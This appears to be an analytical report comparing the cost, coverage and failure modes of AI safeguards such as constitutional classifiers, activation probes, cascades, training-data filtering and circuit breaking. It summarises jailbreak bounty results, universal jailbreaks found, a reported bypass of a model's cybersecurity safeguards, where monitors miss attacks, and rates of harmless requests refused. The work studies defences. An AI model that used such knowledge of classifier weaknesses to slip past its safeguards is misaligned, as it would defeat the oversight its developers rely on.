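The best-known figures for the first generation belong to two different versions, and neither version has all of them.

| | Prototype | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers made from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Main test | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | Automated attacks |
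| Result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success down from 86% to 4.4% |
| Harmless use | Refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Extra serving compute | High | 23.7% |

For the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one strategy. About 183 people made a serious attempt. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues found that the best participant, across all attempts, got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to six of the questions. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend than a system people would pay for, so we can't assume the result holds for the version that refuses less.

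In a sample of the participants' prompts, about 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection could still stop an attacker whose project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and needs ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which understates the attacker's chance because a strategy that works for one step will often work for similar ones.

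The team tested the cheaper version on thousands of machine-generated attacks that used methods absent from its training data. They kept only attacks that worked on a model without safeguards, which helps to explain why 86% got past Claude's own refusals, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often attackers would succeed. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic says is not statistically significant. The 23.7% added cost is an estimate based on the cost per token for a sample of real requests, and it assumes an efficient implementation. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with no special training, cost more and led to more refusals of harmless requests.

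In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

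An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, feedback that real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have patched them. Still, a universal jailbreak only has to be found once, because whoever finds it can share it.

### Four systems on one scale

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation of classifiers and compared it with three successors. They paid people to attack each version and try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

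| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A classifier that sees only the answer "use the second one, but double the amount" can't tell whether it concerns bread or poison. An exchange classifier solves this by checking the request, then checking the answer in batches of tokens together with the request. The existing input classifier did this well, so the team didn't need to train a new model. Vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half. Compute rose by 50%, mainly because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller one that had read every answer.

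Attacks that evade classifiers can also make Claude less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on a test of PhD-level science. Under two attacks that had worked against the first generation of classifiers, it scored 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the scores worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a method that lowers Claude's performance less.

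### Where the compute goes

The cascade puts a small classifier in front of a larger one, as the Gemini cascade does with a probe. The small one costs about a third as much as the large one and reads everything. About 10% of traffic goes on to the large one. With the large classifier's cost per exchange as the unit:

First stage: 1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.333

Second stage: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100

First stage's share: 0.333 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 77%

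The first-stage classifier thus uses more than three quarters of the compute, even though it needs less per run, because it always runs. Reducing the second stage's compute would save little.

The cascade needs 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving comes from newer models and better software, which let the new second-stage classifier, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, run on a third of the exchange classifier's compute even on its own. Using two stages reduces compute by a further factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated from the round figures above.

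The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe that uses almost no compute. This removes 77% of the cascade's 27.8 units, leaving about 6.4. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the total to the 3.5 shown in the table.

### Why a probe and a classifier beat two classifiers

When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the production system doesn't hand the decision over to the classifier. It combines both scores:

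Final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose the system blocks anything that scores above 0. On a harmful exchange, the probe gives 4 and the classifier wrongly gives −2. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, and the system blocks the answer. If the probe made the same mistake as the classifier, both would give −2, and the system would let the answer through whatever the weights.

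Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe alone did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the one made from Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier did much better than either alone, but combining the two classifiers helped only a little. The two classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did, which makes sense because both classifiers are language models reading the same text, whereas the probe reads Claude's internal state.

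The team chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well. None of the attackers had been trying to evade the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### How much safer is the production system?

The vulnerability rates look precise, but they rest on few events:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
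|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 |

At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The production system is probably more robust than the first generation, but these counts aren't enough to rank it against the two systems in between. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the attackers better, which would make the newer systems look less robust than they are.

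Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,736 hours, less than half the time people spent on the 2025 public challenge, where someone did find one. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, either. Experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so whether a universal jailbreak is found depends a good deal on who is looking.

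Software errors are another risk. During the prototype's test, one report seemed successful, but a bug had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and recommend testing the whole service as well as the classifier.

### What the extra compute comes to

The table of four systems gives each system's overhead relative to that of the rebuilt first generation, not relative to Claude. Multiplying 3.5% by the original 23.7% to get 0.83% would assume that the rebuilt version also had an overhead of 23.7%. Nobody knows that it did, because it used a different mix of classifiers, covered more kinds of weapon and guarded a different Claude model.

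Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an absolute overhead of roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That is close to the product, which suggests the two scales are not far apart. But the system was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models. The same classifier adds proportionally more overhead to a model that uses less compute. If Sonnet took a third as much compute as Opus, for example, the overhead would be about 3%.

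The refusal rates aren't comparable either. Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but the first figure is an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, measured on a sample so small that the true increase could have been close to zero. In the like-for-like table, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.050% comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real traffic in the background, while the other three rates come from each system's first week in use.

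### A billion requests

Even 0.05% is a lot of people on a large service. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, one in a million is dangerous, and its classifiers catch 95% of those.

| False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3.8 million | 950 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 950 | 0.19%, or about 1 in 530 |

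Even if the classifiers caught all 1,000 dangerous requests, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 0.2%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.0001%, about 1/500 of the current rate.

A single flag is therefore enough reason to withhold an answer, but a very weak reason to ban a user or call the police. Reviewing 500,000 flags at one minute each would take over 8,000 hours. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence, and Anthropic mentions monitoring for them. But this monitoring would also pick out virologists, who set off the classifier every day for the same innocent reason.

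If 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the false refusals fall on those, an overall rate of 0.05% means the service wrongly blocks 5% of them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry.

### What the classifiers don't cover

A Constitutional Classifier blocks only what its constitution describes. One written for chemical weapons does not block fraud, and extending it takes new rules, new examples and another round of testing by human attackers. Sharma and colleagues suggest the method could also cover misconduct by the model, but all their tests concern people asking for help with weapons. Like other safety classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers protect only models that the developer serves itself, not stolen or downloaded weights.

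### Fable and its fallback model

Anthropic's most capable models now depend heavily on classifiers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone, and its classifiers check for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker Claude model, initially Opus 4.8. Users whose requests are flagged by mistake therefore still get an answer, but a somewhat worse one.

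The fallback made it easier for Anthropic to block far more requests than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to catch many requests it knew were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. It blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic says waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

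Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than 5% therefore did, which is up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the research paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and these classifiers also cover cybersecurity. Still, 0.05% is too optimistic as a general estimate of how often classifiers will intervene with a model this capable. Interconnects found the filters quite sensitive and frustrating, though it accepted that Anthropic was being consistent. It objected more to separate safeguards on developing advanced language models.

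Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable didn't return until 1 July. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier flags more routine coding and debugging than the old one. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

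The episode also shows that it is hard to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first criterion.

This work takes little compute but a lot of staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It is also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks.

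Biologists had the most to complain about. In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% after spending several weeks rewriting the constitution with outside experts and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that students, doctors and patients asking about lab results should notice the difference. But Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. For those users, the alignment tax was nearly the whole difference between the two models. Better classifiers alone may not remove it, because developing a live vaccine can involve growing the same pathogen that an attacker would want.

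The safeguards also made Fable worse at programming tasks. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. The blog post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations ran on the fallback model. That model is less capable, which limits what an attacker gains, but a false alarm can move an innocent user to a model that is easier to attack.

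Fable 5.2 keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and invites organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos through verification programs. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Mythos differs only in its more permissive safeguards. When vetted researchers use Mythos, protection therefore depends more on the vetting and less on the classifiers.

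### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's published design for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, both from 2025, also has two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about a high-risk subject such as biology, and if so, a second classifier that uses more compute judges whether the conversation is harmful. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead.

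Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, so a small model can do it reliably. But every harmless biology question also goes to the compute-heavy stage, so the compute needed rises with the amount of biology traffic. If 2% of a service's traffic is about biology, this design passes on less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe does, but on a service for pharmaceutical companies it could pass on nearly everything. OpenAI may have changed this design for GPT-6, whose greater abilities give OpenAI the same reasons as Anthropic to block more.

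## The seven cases side by side: cost, coverage and failure

A filter that adds 0.83% to training compute is a one-time expense, while a classifier that adds about 1% to serving compute is a daily one, so the similar percentages don't make them equally expensive. The two also don't protect against the same attackers. The table below compares all seven cases. Two cases have two rows each because they involved two measures with different costs and weaknesses.

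M means researchers or a company reported the result for their own system. I means the result is inferred from published figures or from how the measure works. U means unknown.

| Measure | One-off cost | Cost per request | Performance lost | False refusals | Threats covered | Access survived | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.83% of training compute (M) | None (I) | None found on general tests (M) | U | Biothreat facts (M) | Open weights, until someone retrains the model (M) | Model can use missing facts given in the prompt (M) |
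| Token filtering | About 0.15% of training compute at 100 billion active parameters (I) | None (I) | Slight, in biology (M) | No noticeable rise (M) | Medicine, as a stand-in (M) | Open weights, until someone retrains the model (M) | Larger models need relatively less retraining to recover (M) |
| Late data removal (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | U | None (I) | U | U | Software exploits (M) | Open weights (I) | Model still solves 81% of exploit tasks (M) |
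| Rewritten training text | About 3.2% of training compute at 100 billion active parameters (I) | None, or 20 times the arithmetic with Safe Beam Search (I) | None clear (M) | No clear rise (M) | Harmful requests in general (M) | Harmless retraining (M); hostile retraining (U) | Best result depends on Safe Beam Search (I) |
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | 1.8% of pretraining compute, plus labels (M) | None (I) | Up to 12 points on one test (M) | U | Whatever raters reward (I) | API; retraining weakens it (I) | Model follows harmful instructions (M) |
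| Circuit breaking | 20 minutes on one chip for a small model (M) | None (I) | Under 1 point (M) | Up from 2.2% to 6.2% in one model (M) | Kinds of harm in its examples (M) | API; a little retraining removes it (M) | Attackers with full access (M) |
| Run-time steering | U | Under 0.001% of serving compute (I) | 10 points on one mathematics test (M) | U | Traits such as sycophancy (M) | API only (I) | Side effects on other behaviour (M) |
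| Activation probe (Gemini) | U | Under 0.01% of a full classifier's cost (M) | None (I) | Flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts (M) | Requests for cyberattacks (M) | API only (I) | Missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks (M) |
| Probe and classifier (Claude) | U | About 1% of serving compute (I) | U | 0.05% of traffic (M) | Weapons named in its constitution (M) | API only (I) | Skilled attackers with time and tools (I) |

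Four of the nine rows have no figure for one-off cost. Research groups tend to itemise their compute, while companies with deployed safeguards publish running costs but say little about what it took to build the safeguards. Four rows, including two of those missing a one-off cost, have no figure for the false refusal rate, in some cases because the models were never trained to refuse anything.

Most of the low figures for lost performance come from broad tests, which can miss a large loss in one subject. After RMU, the model scored close to chance on virology questions, but this barely lowered its average across 57 subjects.

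### Percentages into dollars

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run and $5 billion a year on serving its models. Both figures are assumptions worth checking against published estimates.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. As of July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An older Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, so the reference laboratory is slightly ahead of the published estimates.

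Serving costs are harder to find, because companies rarely separate them from research costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that this spending covers more than serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving and $4.1 billion on research and training, so serving was about 40% of the total. If that share still holds, Anthropic now spends about $16 billion a year on serving, roughly three times as much as the reference laboratory.

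| Measure | Overhead | Once | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.83% of training | $8.3 million | |
| RLHF, at InstructGPT's share | 1.8% of training | $18 million | |
| Rewriting and scoring text | 3.2% of training | $32 million | |
| First-generation classifiers | 23.7% of serving | | $1.19 billion |
| Current probe and classifier, inferred | 0.83% of serving | | about $41 million |
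| The same, by Anthropic's figure | 1% of serving | | $50 million |
| Gemini probe with Flash as second stage | 3% to 8% of serving | | $150 million to $400 million |

The 0.83% figure appears twice by coincidence. The classifier's 0.83% mixes figures for two systems, so Anthropic's 1% is safer to use.

The $8.3 million for the filter is probably far too high. Deep Ignorance measured the 0.83% on a small model, and the share shrinks as models grow. If the laboratory trains on 50 trillion tokens, about 90 times as many as in Deep Ignorance, the same filter would need about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That costs about $10,000 if the chips work as efficiently as in training, or about $700,000 if they sit idle as much as in the original project. If a small classifier is too crude, the laboratory could instead spend the $8.3 million on having a classifier with 60 billion parameters read every token of its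 training set.

For probes, by contrast, counting FLOPs underestimates the cost. The probe on Reflection AI's Beam added only 0.0015% to the FLOPs, which would be $75,000 a year for this laboratory. But it also lowered the chips' output by 4.8% when it shared them with the model. To serve the same users, the laboratory would need about 5% more chips, at $250 million a year. Better engineering could presumably remove most of that extra cost.

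### How long before a classifier costs more than a filter?

The filter's one-off cost and the classifier's running cost are equal after:

Break-even time in years = (filter's share × training cost) ÷ (classifier's share × yearly serving cost)

If both shares are 0.83%, the filter's payback time is $8.3 million ÷ $41.5 million per year = 0.2 years, or 73 days. The equal shares cancel out, so the payback time depends only on the ratio of training cost to annual serving cost. Compared with first-generation classifiers, the filter would pay for itself in under three days.

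The serving cost in the formula is for the models that share this training run, which may be only part of the company's traffic:

| Yearly serving cost of these models | Break-even with a 0.83% classifier | Break-even with a 23.7% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2 years | 26 days |
| $5 billion | 73 days | 2.6 days |
| $16 billion | 23 days | 19 hours |

If the laboratory withdrew the model after two months, the classifier would have cost about $7 million, slightly less than the filter. After a year, it would have cost five times as much as the filter. For a model with little traffic, the classifier might never cost as much as the filter, because few models stay in service for two years.

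The relevant lifetime is how long the underlying pretrained model stays in use, even under new product names. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the effects of a filter applied before K3's pretraining would have carried over to the new model at no extra cost.

Growth in traffic shortens the break-even time only slightly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If the laboratory's serving costs grew as fast, starting from $5 billion a year, break-even would come after 64 days instead of 73. But the classifier would cost about $90 million over the year instead of $41 million.

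If the filter costs a more realistic $700,000, it breaks even in about six days, so on compute alone a filter costs less than a classifier for almost any widely used model. But it can't replace the classifier, because a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone pastes into the prompt.

### What the compute figures leave out

All of these sums count only chips. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing frontier models, and hardware for 47% to 67%, according to Epoch AI's study of development costs. Labour is probably a larger share of the cost of safety measures, because they use so little compute. If 20 people work on a filter for a year at an assumed $500,000 each, their time costs $10 million, which is more than the high estimate for the computing.

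Finding out whether a measure works can also cost more than the measure. The only direct test of a filter is to train one model with it and one without. If the reference laboratory did this at 1% of the scale of its main run, the two models would cost $20 million. Large companies spend heavily on experiments in general. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs behind released models took only 10% to 23% of research compute at three AI companies. The training overhead percentages in the big table exclude the rest of that compute.

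People do much of the testing of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that people spent about 4,720 hours attacking their prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At an assumed $100 an hour, that much skilled labour would cost nearly $500,000, although Anthropic paid bounties for results rather than wages. Anthropic would have to repeat at least some of this testing after any major change to the classifiers.

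Labelled data looks cheap by comparison. The WMDP material behind the Deep Ignorance filter cost over $200,000, and InstructGPT's rankings would cost between $60,000 and $800,000. These sums matter to a university group but hardly to a company with a billion-dollar training run. Such a company may instead lack people it trusts who know enough about, say, nerve agents to write the labels.

Tice and colleagues count how hard a method is to implement as part of the safety tax, alongside lost capability, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training. Waiting for a safeguard can also cost money. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $890 million a week in the second quarter of 2026. If a week's wait cost the company 1% of that, it would lose about $9 million, more than the laboratory's filter would cost at the full 0.83%.

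### The cost of changing one's mind

A developer that later decides a classifier covers the wrong things can change its threshold immediately, but must retrain it to apply a new policy. Retraining may take only days, but Anthropic's full revisions have taken longer. Fable was offline for 19 days in June 2026 while Anthropic dealt with the reported bypass and trained a new cybersecurity classifier, and rewriting the biology rules took several weeks.

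If a filter removed too much, the developer can train the finished model on the missing text, whereas a filter that removed too little can't be corrected until the next pretraining run. Deep Ignorance used 305 million tokens for fine-tuning, about 0.055% as many as in the original training. The same share of the reference laboratory's $1 billion training run would cost about $550,000. The fine-tuning restored only part of the lost knowledge, so a full repair would cost more, though still very little compared with the whole run.

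If dangerous text got through the filter, the model has already learned it. Unlearning and circuit breaking can suppress the knowledge only weakly, and removing it properly means pretraining again. A laboratory that serves its own models would add a classifier and fix the filter for the next run. If it does one run a year and discovers the mistake halfway through the year, the classifier would cost about $21 million until the next run. A laboratory that has released open weights can't add a classifier to the copies already on other people's machines.

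This asymmetry is a reason to filter aggressively when in doubt, at least on subjects where the developer can put the text back.

Measures that change the weights after pretraining fall between filters and classifiers in how much work they take to redo. A developer can repeat refusal training or circuit breaking in hours, but must then retest the model because either may have changed other behavior.

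### What the measures have in common

Three of the systems that use the least compute are cascades, in which a light first check handles most inputs and passes the rest to a heavier one. The keyword search in Deep Ignorance cleared about 92% of documents. Gemini's probe classifies about 92% of prompts on its own, and Claude's clears 94.5% of traffic. On saved attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a small classifier together could outperform the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller in deployment, where the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic and so reduces the classifier's work only about 18-fold.

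Most of the measures also cover a single subject, such as biothreats, medicine, cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The exceptions, RLHF and rewritten training text, cover conduct in general, but there is little evidence that either keeps working after someone retrains the model to behave badly. A laboratory worried about five dangerous subjects would need five filters, or five sets of rules for its classifiers, and would have to repeat most of the labour for each one. It would not have to repeat everything, because a keyword search can cover all five subjects at once and one classifier can score several in one pass.

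None of the measures reliably stops an attacker who adapts to it, but the evidence for this varies widely. Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers for thousands of hours, so the classifiers' weaknesses are well documented. A model rewrote the attacks on Gemini's probe and had one try at each. Apparently nobody outside Moonshot has tested how filtering affected Kimi's exploit skill. A developer who picked the measure with the fewest known failures might be picking the one that people had attacked least.

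Attackers also need different things for different measures. Undoing training-data filtering takes the model's weights, some computing and a good collection of the text that was removed, and the computing costs little compared with the text. Getting past a classifier takes patience and skill but not the weights. An attack on a service also leaves records that the company can use to close the gap, while retraining a downloaded model leaves no such records.

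### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The published results use seven different scales:

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 35.25% | Correct answers on a biothreat exam where guessing gets 25% |
| Token filtering | 7,000-fold | Slowdown in learning to predict medical text |
| Late data removal | 81.0% | Exploit tasks solved within three attempts |
| Rewritten training text | 8.4% | Harmful requests answered, after retraining on mathematics |
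| Circuit breaking | 3.8% | Harmful requests answered by Llama, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack |
| Gemini probe | 2.6% | Errors, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks |
| Probe and classifier | 0.00505 per 1,000 | Attempts that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions |

The results can't be meaningfully ranked by size, from Claude's probe and classifier as the smallest to token filtering as the largest, because they measure different things. Exam scores and exploit tests measure a model's capabilities, while attack success measures its behavior on a given set of prompts.

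Repeated attempts also help more against the circuit-broken model than against the filtered one. If each attack on the circuit-broken model has an independent 3.8% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Asking a filtered model the same exam question 100 times helps much less, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which reply is right.

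One research team can report very different figures for similar defences. The best probe in the study by Cunningham and colleagues let through about 1.4% of saved attacks. The production system, which combines a probe with a classifier, had about 0.0005% high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in live testing, nearly 3,000 times less. Adding the classifier falls well short of explaining that difference. In the first test, a single harmful answer counted as a success. In the live test, an attack had to work on at least six questions, and every failed experiment by every participant counted as an attempt. A tester who uses software to send thousands of slight variations will lower the rate per attempt without making the system safer.

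Which of Anthropic's systems looks best depends on the measure. The production system had the fewest vulnerabilities found per attempt. But its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while those in the exchange classifier took longer on average, and the only one in that classifier that got answers to every question took 100 hours. These times cover only the participants who succeeded. In total, participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system to find its one vulnerability, which is closer to what an attacker should expect to spend.

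The measures might be compared by the money or time an attacker needs to defeat them. For a filter, that would be the price of retraining, and for a classifier, the hours of work needed to get past it. But the attacks would also have to achieve the same result. Retraining the Deep Ignorance model for less than $100 of computing yields better marks on an exam about harmless facts, while an attack on Claude counts only if it extracts detailed answers about weapons. A fair comparison would apply each measure to copies of the same model, give equally skilled attackers the same access to every copy, and record how much money and time they spent to get the same answers.

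## Dividing a fixed safety budget

Nobody has compared the seven measures in one fair test, but laboratories still have to decide each year how much to spend on each. A small mathematical model shows what that decision depends on, even though nobody knows the right values for its inputs.

### Two stages and a budget of 100

Suppose a laboratory divides its money between two of the four stages, say training data and outputs. Each stage has a miss rate, m, which is the share of dangerous cases it fails to stop. If the laboratory spends x on a stage:

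m(x) = f + (1 − f) × e^(−kx)

Here f is the share of cases the stage misses however much the laboratory spends. For a data filter, these include every case where the user pastes the removed text into the prompt. The constant k sets how fast spending reduces the other misses. With f = 0.1 and k = 0.05, each unit of money removes about 5% of the remaining avoidable misses. The miss rate starts at 100%, drops to 17.4% after 50 units and 10.6% after 100, and never goes below 10%.

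Assume that the stages miss independently, so a case that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The residual risk, R, is then the product of the two miss rates:

R = m₁(x₁) × m₂(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ = 100

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log m₁(x₁) + log m₂(x₂)

Now move a very small amount of money from stage 2 to stage 1. Write m′ for the change in a stage's miss rate per extra unit of money, which is negative because spending reduces misses. For each unit moved, log R changes by:

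m₁′ ÷ m₁ − m₂′ ÷ m₂

If this is negative, the move lowers the risk, and if it is positive, moving money the other way does. At the best split neither move helps, so:

−m₁′ ÷ m₁ = −m₂′ ÷ m₂

Each side is the proportion by which one more unit of spending would cut that stage's miss rate. The laboratory should move money to the stage with the higher proportion until the two are equal. With more than two stages, the proportion should be equal across all the stages that get money. A stage should get none if its first unit of spending would cut its miss rate by a smaller proportion than that.

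With all 100 units on one stage, another unit there would cut the risk by 0.3%, while the first unit on the empty stage would cut it by 4.5%. Because the two stages are identical, the best split is 50 units each. Each stage then misses 17.4% of cases, and together they miss 0.174 × 0.174, or 3.0%, compared with 10.6% when one stage gets the whole budget.

### When both stages miss the same cases

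The 3.0% figure assumes that the two stages miss cases independently. If every case that gets past one stage also gets past the other, the second stage adds nothing, and the residual risk is the lower of the two miss rates. An even split then leaves 17.4%, which is worse than the 10.6% from spending the whole budget on one stage.

Between these two extremes, the stages might all miss the same 10% of cases however much is spent, while their other misses would be independent.

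| Split of the budget | Independent misses | Same blind spot, otherwise independent | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 90 and 10 | 7.1% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 70 and 30 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| 50 and 50 | 3.0% | 10.6% | 17.4% |

In the middle column, the split makes no difference. A second stage helps in this example only because it has a different blind spot from the first. When choosing a second measure, a laboratory should therefore care less about its average score than about whether it stops the attacks that the first measure never stops.

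Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to a technique that fails in unusual ways, even if it fails more often than one similar to those developers already use.

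Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that starts deceiving its trainers early. By their account, RLHF fails under five of the conditions, and the version that replaces human raters with an AI fails under those five and one more. Representation engineering, the family that includes steering and circuit breaking, fails under only two, which are early deception and learning the wrong lesson from safety training. RLHF also fails under both, so adding representation engineering to it would not protect against either. The comparison is theoretical, Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it leaves out data filtering and monitoring.

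In published experiments on combined safeguards, the measures' misses overlap more than chance would predict, but not completely. In Deep Ignorance, filtering and circuit breaking each covered a weakness of the other, and adding Anthropic's probe to a classifier improved it much more than adding a second classifier did. Measures that work at different stages seem to miss different cases, while similar measures largely miss the same ones, which favours splitting the budget across stages. If the stages behave identically in some share of cases and independently in the rest, an even split beats concentrating the budget on one stage until that share reaches about 53%.

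There is little evidence on whether safety measures fail independently, because few studies report the miss rate of each measure alone and of both together on the same set of attacks. If two measures each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks should get past both. A joint miss rate of 5% would show that they miss many of the same attacks.

The product rule also applies only where each stage can stop a case by itself. A harmful request gets through a cascade if either detector misses it, so a cascade shouldn't count as two layers of protection. Where each stage can block a request by itself, false refusals add up, so two stages that each block 0.05% of harmless requests will together block up to 0.1%.

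### Attackers who keep trying

The model assumes a fixed list of dangerous cases, but an attacker chooses which cases to try. If attempts succeed 3.0% of the time under the even split and 10.6% of the time under the concentrated budget, an attacker needs about 33 tries on average against the first and about nine against the second. The even split therefore makes the attacker do three and a half times as much work, which is less protection than a reader might infer from the 3.0% figure.

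The advantage nearly disappears if the attacker can tell which stage blocked an attempt. Each stage alone lets through 17.4% of attempts, so the attacker needs about six tries to get past the first and six more to get past the second. If the two bypasses still work when combined, the tries add instead of multiplying, and the attacker needs roughly 12 rather than 33.

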